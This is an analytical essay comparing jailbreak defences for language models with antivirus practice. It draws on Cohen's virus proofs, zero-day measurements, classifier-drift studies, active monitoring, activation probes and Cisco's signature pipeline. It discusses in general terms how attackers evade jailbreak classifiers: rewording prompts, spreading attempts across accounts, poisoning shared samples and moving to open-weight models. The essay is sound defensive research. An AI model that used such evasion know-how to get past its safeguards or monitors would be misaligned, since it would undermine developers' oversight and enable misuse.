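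Several groups have compared jailbreak defences with antivirus software. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe Cisco's system for protecting its customers' language models. They conclude that no such product can guarantee that attacks will fail, so the vendor needs several layers of defence and frequent updates, as with malware protection. *Preventing Jailbreak Prompts as Malicious Tools for Cybercriminals* (2024) also compares jailbreaks to malware and recommends layered defences that adapt. These are mostly arguments from analogy, and Cisco has a commercial interest in the conclusion, so the historical measurements matter more.

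### Cohen's proof

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can identify all viruses without error. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) defines a virus as a program that infects other programs. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector classifies it as harmless. The detector would then be wrong whether it classified the program as harmless or as a virus.

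Cohen's proof rules out only a perfect virus detector. A detector could still make very few mistakes, or catch every virus by blocking every program. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and missed viruses to catch a large number. The proof also doesn't carry over directly to jailbreaks, because it relies on a program that can run the detector and act on the result, and a jailbreak is only text. Better evidence that jailbreak classifiers fail comes from people who have broken them, such as Nasr and colleagues.

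Cohen's remarks about individual viruses are more relevant. He described a virus that always has 1234567 as its first line. A program that checks for that line will stop the virus until the attacker changes the line to 123456. He thought that a defender could write a check to detect any particular virus, and that an attacker could write a virus to evade any particular check. He also described a virus that inserts random statements between its working parts, so that each copy looks different. Malware authors later used self-changing programs of this kind, called polymorphic malware, to evade signatures.

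### How long attacks stayed unknown

A signature can't protect anyone until the antivirus company has a sample. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) measured how long attackers had been exploiting software flaws before the flaws became public, which is known as a zero-day attack. The researchers used Symantec's records of program files downloaded since 2008 to the machines of 11 million customers who had consented. Once Symantec knew that a file was malicious, the researchers could search the records for its first appearance.

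Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which were not previously known as zero-days. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with a median of 8 months and a mean of 312 days. They regard these durations as lower bounds, because some attacks may have begun before the records did. Their method could find only flaws that were eventually disclosed, and it missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had already reported, partly because many of those attacks used polymorphic files.

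Fifteen of the 18 attacks reached no more than 102 of the 11 million machines before disclosure, so there were few victims who could have noticed them. These attacks correspond to the private jailbreak in the exposure model, which faster repairs hardly affect.

After a flaw was disclosed, other attackers began to exploit it too. The number of attacks on it rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, and new malicious files exploiting it also became far more common. Among flaws that attackers began to exploit only after disclosure, 42% came under attack within 30 days. A jailbreak could spread in the same way once somebody publishes it, and a quick update helps most at that point.

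### How detectors lose accuracy

Machine learning can recognise malware that no signature matches, but a trained classifier becomes outdated as malware changes. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, studied this with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They tested DREBIN, a well-known classifier, in the usual way, by mixing the apps from all three years and holding some back for testing, and its F1 score was 0.91. When they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on those from the next two years, the score fell to 0.58, and it caught 48% of the malware in an average month.

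The first test was too easy because malware comes in families. If the training data includes one member of a family from 2016, the classifier will probably recognise the others, but a classifier trained in 2014 can't have had any of them in its training data. Benchmarks of jailbreak classifiers have the same problem when the training and test attacks come from the same toolkit. Anthropic's test used earlier attacks for training and later ones for testing, which avoided part of this problem.

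Pendlebury and colleagues then measured how much retraining helped. Each month, they retrained DREBIN with the correct labels for some of the apps it had classified with the least confidence. The scores are averages over the two years.

| Apps labelled each month | Apps labelled in two years | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 |
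| All | 71,988 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1% of the apps recovered more than half as much of the lost performance as labelling all of them. The researchers cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, 709 apps would take about nine days and all 71,988 would take 900. The result supports a central premise of rapid response, that a few well-chosen examples can recover much of the lost performance. But even complete monthly retraining left DREBIN well below 0.91. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), also found that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

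*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on jailbreaks. The researchers collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They also retrained a detector every week on new prompts labelled by the detector itself. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, about as much as retraining with human labels did.

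These results look much better than the Android ones, but the test was easier. Most of the jailbreaks came from public collections, including a website where users voted for the ones that worked, and many were probably variations on popular templates. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or didn't adapt to it. Self-labelling works only while new jailbreaks resemble old ones enough for the detector to label them correctly, and the researchers say it fails on completely new kinds.

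### From patterns to behaviour

Antivirus companies responded to polymorphic malware partly by watching what programs do. Antivirus software may run a suspicious file in an isolated environment, or monitor it on the customer's machine, and block it if it does something harmful. Changing the file's code doesn't help an attacker if the program still behaves the same way.

Detecting viruses by their behaviour is also imperfect. Cohen pointed out that a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a working program, counts as a virus by his definition when it produces a new version of itself. Viruses also use system services that legitimate programs need. A behavioural detector therefore has to distinguish harmful from legitimate uses of the same action.

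A language model's answer is the closest thing it has to behaviour, and output classifiers already check it. Piet and colleagues went further with a method they call active monitoring. When a prompt gets a harmful answer, their system separates the suspected jailbreak from the question, attaches it to other questions known to be harmful, and sends these to a language model. If the model answers them too, the text is probably a general-purpose jailbreak. With 1% of harmless prompts wrongly flagged, active monitoring missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while the weekly retrained detector missed 0.2%. But the retrained detector missed some computer-generated attacks of kinds it had never seen, and active monitoring caught some of these. The researchers suggest using active monitoring to alert human analysts rather than to retrain the detector automatically, because its false positives could spoil the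 training data.

Other methods examine the model's internal activations. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) recommends this because attackers can get past keyword filters by paraphrasing, and trained filters need continual updates. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* makes a similar case for probes like those Cunningham and colleagues tested. According to the company, attackers find it much harder to manipulate the model's internal state than its final output, and the probes and the separate classifiers catch different things. This suggests that behavioural methods could let developers update less often, though attackers may still find inputs that fool these methods.

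Security products still use signatures alongside these methods. According to Swanda and colleagues, most modern products rely mainly on machine learning because it generalises better. But a new signature is quicker to release than a retrained model and its effects are more predictable, so Cisco uses signatures as a stopgap against jailbreaks.

Every night, Cisco's system collects the previous day's research papers and security reports. It scores each one by the technique, the models affected, the credibility of the source and how easy the attack is to use. Analysts review the highest-scoring reports. If an attack follows a fixed template, they write a rule for it in YARA, a tool originally made for identifying malware. Cisco checks the rule against its stored prompts, then releases it gradually. Meanwhile, the team generates training data for its classifier, which takes several days to weeks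 to release in a new version.

This closely resembles rapid response, with a signature used until the retrained classifier is ready. Swanda and colleagues don't report how long a signature takes to create or how many attacks it stops, so their paper shows that a company thinks the antivirus approach is worth copying, but not how well it works on jailbreaks.

### Where jailbreaks differ from malware

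Some differences make updating easier for an AI developer than for an antivirus company, and others make it harder.

| | Malware | Jailbreaks | Whom the difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery of updates | Machines receive them at different times | A hosted model's users all get them at once | Defender |
| View of attacks | The company sees data only from some customers | The developer can see most use of its hosted model | Defender |
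| Spread | Some programs copy themselves | People have to pass them on | Defender |
| Unpatched copies | The owner usually wants protection | The owner of an open-weight copy may be the attacker | Attacker |
| Testing | Attackers can test privately on their own machines | A test costs one query, but the developer can log it | Depends on monitoring |
| Disguises | A changed program must still run | A reworded prompt must still work on the model | Attacker, slightly |
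| Harmless lookalikes | The same harmless files recur on many machines | Harmless and harmful prompts can use the same words | Attacker |
| Repair of harm | The owner can often clean the machine | Nobody can recall an answer | Attacker |

Central updating is probably the defender's greatest advantage. Bilge and Dumitras cited research showing that a typical Windows user had to manage 14 separate update mechanisms, and people often delayed installing patches. More than half of the signatures for the zero-day flaws Bilge and Dumitras studied were still detecting attacks when they wrote. The developer of a hosted model can block a jailbreak for all ordinary users before anyone publishes it, so the defence would already be working when attacks surged after publication. This advantage doesn't extend to accounts exempt from the classifiers or to platforms where the classifiers are off by mistake.

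A bad update also reaches everyone at once. Swanda and colleagues list several cases in which security vendors broke their customers' critical systems, including an update that CrowdStrike sent to Windows machines in July 2024. An AI developer can restore the old classifier from one place, whereas a computer that won't start can't download a correction. For a classifier, the more likely danger is that false positives build up slowly over many updates, perhaps unnoticed at first.

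Open-weight models weaken the comparison with antivirus software most. An antivirus company and the owner of an infected computer both want the infection removed, so the company can eventually reach most machines. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to install a safeguard. As open-weight models improve, an attacker who loses access to a hosted model gives up less by switching to an open-weight one, however quickly the hosted model's safeguards are updated.

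Jailbreaks and viruses differ less in how they can be disguised than it first appears. A request can be reworded in countless ways, but Cohen's random statements also gave a virus a very large number of forms. In both fields, attackers have to preserve whatever makes the attack work. A malware author can check privately that a disguised version still works, while someone testing jailbreaks on a hosted model sends the developer a record of every failure. That record helps the developer only if its monitoring detects the attempts, and attackers can spread them over many accounts.

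Harmless inputs that resemble attacks are a more serious problem for jailbreak classifiers than for antivirus software. The records that Bilge and Dumitras used contained 32 billion downloads of about 300 million different files, or more than 100 downloads per file on average. An antivirus company can therefore learn that a common file is safe and stop worrying about it. Many prompts appear only once, so a developer can't build a list of safe ones in the same way. A developer may also be unable to tell a prompt's purpose from its wording, since a toxicologist and a poisoner can ask the same question. A program that secretly encrypts a stranger's files, by contrast, has few innocent uses.

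Whether harm can be repaired depends on what the attacker wants. Cleaning a machine can remove a virus, although Cohen warned that other infected programs could reinfect it. Cleaning can't take back secrets that the attacker has already copied. A harmful answer can't be taken back either, so espionage is a better precedent for it than an ordinary virus infection.

### Sharing samples between companies

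Antivirus companies exchange samples and findings, so no company has to find every attack itself. VirusTotal, for example, checks files with many antivirus products and reports the results. Pendlebury and colleagues could build their dataset because AndroZoo, a public collection of more than 8.5 million Android apps, includes VirusTotal results for most of them. They counted an app as malicious if at least four products flagged it and as harmless if none did. Symantec also gave researchers access to the field data behind the zero-day study.

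AI developers have promised something similar. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, in 2023. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic Launch Frontier Model Forum to Promote Safe AI*, the group promised secure ways for companies and governments to share information about safety and risks.

The clearest public example of sharing since then concerns model copying. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies use the Forum to exchange information about competitors who train their own models on the answers of American ones. The article compares this with the way cybersecurity companies routinely swap data on attacks. This example shows that rival developers can cooperate when they have a strong commercial reason, but not that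 they exchange jailbreaks.

The Forum has also published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, on much the same questions as Anthropic's draft scale. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then. Kumari, in *Explained*, notes that the scale covers attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards, so it leaves out jailbreaks that help with biological or chemical weapons.

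But a severity score isn't enough for another company to repair its own classifier. It needs the jailbreak itself, or a detailed description of how it works, to generate variants. There appears to be no public evidence that the large developers routinely share either with each other, though they could be doing so privately.

Sharing observed jailbreaks between companies could be especially useful with proliferation, since one example of a new strategy may be enough to start updating a classifier. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the first company to detect it could shorten the time that all of them are exposed. The benefit is less certain than it is for malware, because a malicious Windows program threatens Windows machines whichever antivirus product they run, while a jailbreak for one model may fail on another. A shared collection would also be valuable to thieves, and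 an attacker could try to corrupt several classifiers at once by submitting tampered samples like those Huang and colleagues tested.

Developers could share measurements at less risk. Bilge and Dumitras measured how long attacks had gone unnoticed by searching old records for files that Symantec had since identified. An AI developer that keeps conversations could search them for each newly discovered jailbreak and publish the time between its first use and its detection. The search would have to match meaning as well as exact text to avoid missing reworded versions, much as Bilge and Dumitras's search missed polymorphic files. Even a partial search would provide the figure most obviously missing from the public record. Outsiders can't run this search because privacy restrictions keep them from testing on developers' traffic, as Piet and colleagues point out.

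### Widespread attacks and targeted ones

The antivirus record is most encouraging for attacks that many people copy. The first victims are unprotected, but antivirus companies use samples from their machines to protect everyone else. A company can count this as a success because it aims to protect most of its customers most of the time. Rapid response should work similarly against people who copy jailbreaks from public forums, and it should be faster than antivirus software because classifiers are updated centrally.

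The comparison is misleading when people use it to argue that quick updates will stop a careful attacker who needs to succeed only once. The closest precedents are the zero-day attacks that reached a few dozen machines and went unnoticed for months. Signature updates did not stop these attacks until somebody found them. A developer with good monitoring has a better chance of noticing such an attacker than Symantec did, because the attacker has to use the developer's service.
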